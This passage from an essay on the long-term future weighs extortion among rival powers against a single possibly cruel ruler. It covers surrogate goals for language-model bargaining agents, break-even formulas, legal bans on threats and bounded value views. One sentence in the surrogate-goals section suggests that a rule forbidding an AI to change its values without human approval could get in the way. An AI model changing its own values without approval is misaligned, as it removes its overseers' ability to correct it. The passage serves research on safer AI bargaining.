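Another approach is to make carrying out a threat harmless without changing its chance of success. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent to draw threats away from what that person really cares about. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob tells his agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to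 burn the money and has the same chance of getting what she wants, but if the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing.

They tested whether agents built on language models could respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an equally costly ordinary threat, using 101 scenarios that each included both. Training a model on examples and using three separate prompts both worked much better than simply instructing it. The first prompt asked the model to detect a threat to burn money, the second to translate it into an ordinary threat, and the third to respond to the translation alone. This three-step method also had the fewest side effects, such as making a model care about burned money when nobody was threatening anyone. The experiments examined how the threatened agent responds, but the threatener also has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. In the three-step method, the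 model never acquires that goal, so a threatener would have to trust the software around the model.

If everyone used surrogate goals successfully, the term k·t would disappear. With t at 1% and k at 100, the value of the rivals' future would rise from about −0.5 to just under 0.5. Losses from successful extortion would remain and might grow, because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, agents who expect conflict to be less damaging may demand more. The Center also thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but this could stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal it needs when nobody is available to approve it.

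### A cruel ruler under the same harm weight

A sole ruler has no rivals left to extort him, but he may want harm for its own sake. He might enjoy cruelty, or take no pleasure in it and still believe that his enemies deserve to suffer for ever. Let b be the probability of such a ruler and u the share of resources he spends on the worst harms. The ruler's future is then worth s − k·b·u, and the break-even share becomes

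t* = (m − s + k·b·u) / (m + k)

Here s must count only the goods. Otherwise, an evaluator who has already given cruel rulers a negative score in s would count the harm twice.

Let b = 0.05, about the middle of Seth Herd's 1–10% range for a very bad outcome, and u = 0.02, so that b·u is 0.1%. The last column of the table assumes that the ruler's harms are a tenth as bad per unit of resources as the worst harms, since he has no reason to aim at what the evaluator hates most.

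| Harm weight (k) | Ruler never spends on harms | 5% chance of a ruler who spends 2% on the worst harms | Same, but his harms are a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.31% |
| 1,000 | 0.030% | 0.13% | 0.040% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 0.10% | 0.013% |

Up to a k of about 100, the chance of a cruel ruler changes the threshold only a little. As k grows further, t* approaches b·u, and m and s stop mattering. The comparison then depends only on which future has higher expected spending on the worst things. Rivals with a 10% chance of spending 1% of all resources on executed threats would tie with this ruler. At such weights, both futures may be worse than extinction, and the ruler's has negative value once k exceeds 200.

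Nobody has a good estimate of either quantity. Forethought says it has not looked closely at threats and that there is little public writing about them, partly because learning about the topic can make threats more likely. The harm a single ruler might do is just as uncertain. If one ruler in a hundred were cruel and spent half of everything on harms, b·u would be 0.5%, five times the figure above.

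Some of the rivals may also be cruel. If the cruel ones hold a share b₀ of all resources and each spends a share u of its resources on harms, only the difference b − b₀ counts against the ruler, and t* approaches u(b − b₀). With b₀ at 1%, that limit is 0.08%. If the winner is no crueller on average than a rival drawn at random, the limit is zero, and an evaluator with a very high k would prefer the ruler if she expected any executed threats.

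Trade gives the rivals an advantage that the formula leaves out. Someone with a harm weight of 100 would give up almost 100 units of resources to prevent one unit of cruelty, while a power that enjoys cruelty might stop for slightly more than one. At b₀ = 1% and u = 0.02, preventing all the cruelty this way would take about 0.02% of all resources. Nobody could make the same offer to a cruel sole ruler, who already owns everything. But such trades also reward powers that only pretend to enjoy cruelty.

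### Whether a law could forbid threats

An enforcer could remove this danger by banning extortion, but it would have to tell extortion apart from honest trade. Forethought doubts that powers with different values would agree on such a law or that it would last. Legal systems already punish blackmail and release people from contracts signed under duress, but they do not rule out value-destroying threats. Forethought takes this as a sign that an objective line between extortion and trade may be very hard to draw.

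Elhauge's *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016) proposes that a threat is coercive if it is "contrived", meaning that the threatened act would not have happened if threats had been impossible. By this test, a power that enjoys cruelty may sell a promise to stop, but Alice, who would otherwise have left Bob's animals alone, may not. An enforcer would need to know what each party would have done otherwise, which is the problem Ord found in moral trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that some groups could modify themselves so that they produce things others regard as bad unless they are paid. If Alice made herself want to mistreat animals, her threat would no longer be contrived.

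A law could instead forbid the worst harms whatever the motive. This seems workable for extreme suffering, which most powers would probably want to prevent. It would do less for someone whose worst outcome nobody else cares about, and negotiating which harms to forbid would reveal to potential extortionists what each party fears most.

Agreement may be easiest to reach early on. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that extortion makes people worse off on average, so anyone who doesn't know whether they will be making threats or receiving them has reason to support measures against it. That support may disappear once the strong know that they are strong, and even willing parties may leave the burden to others. But the law could be worthwhile even if it had large drawbacks. If t were 1% and k were 100, a law that ended all executed threats but halved m would raise the value of the rivals'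 future from about −0.5 to 0.25, just above the ruler's 0.2.

### When value has a ceiling

The formula for t* applies to evaluators with linear values. If a view limits how good a future can be, the effect of threats depends on how it combines goods and harms. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish joint aggregation, which subtracts harms from goods before applying the limit, from separate aggregation, which limits goods and harms separately and then adds the results.

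Suppose an evaluator who aggregates jointly is fully satisfied once goods exceed harms by 1% of attainable value on the linear scale. If m is 0.5 and k is 100, the rivals' future gets a perfect score if t is below 0.488%, and a score of zero at 0.498%. If k is 1, they can use almost a third of all resources on executed threats and still get a perfect score. Forethought accordingly thinks a mostly great future is likely on this kind of view if harms don't weigh heavily, and unlikely if they do. Moorhouse and MacAskill count the sudden drop against the view, since it seems odd that one more pleasant solar system could turn a future as good as extinction into a near-perfect one.

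On a view that aggregates goods and harms separately and treats them alike, harms matter far sooner. If one excellent solar system takes a future more than halfway to the upper limit, then one solar system's worth of harms takes it more than halfway to the lower limit. The accessible universe contains some twenty billion galaxies, so any noticeable t brings harms to the lower limit and makes the total score zero at best.

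For this evaluator, the probability that anyone creates serious harm matters more than the amount. If a single ruler has a 5% chance of being cruel, and each of ten independent powers has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of the ten is cruel is about 10%. The ruler is then better even without any threats, and adding more powers strengthens the case for the ruler, as it does with destroyers. But this holds only if a kind ruler would prevent nearly all other serious harm. If a solar system's worth of misery would exist under any government, for example among neglected digital minds, both futures are near the lower limit and differ little.

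On this view, harms done in a violent struggle for sole power count against the ruler because later goods cannot fully make up for them. Forethought notes that atrocities in the near future could therefore put a mostly great future out of reach, but doubts that this matters much in practice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find a lower limit implausible, because someone near the limit would accept almost any amount of further suffering in exchange for a small good. Without one, the amount of harm matters again, and harms can easily outweigh all the goods. In one of their illustrations, the best feasible future has a value of 1 on each of three views. The worst has a value of −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third, which has no lower limit. An evaluator who finds the three views equally likely and averages their scores would use a harm weight of about 3,300. The average depends on the same arbitrary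 choice of scale as before. If she accepts it, t* in the cruel ruler example is 0.11%, almost exactly the 0.1% he is expected to spend on harms.
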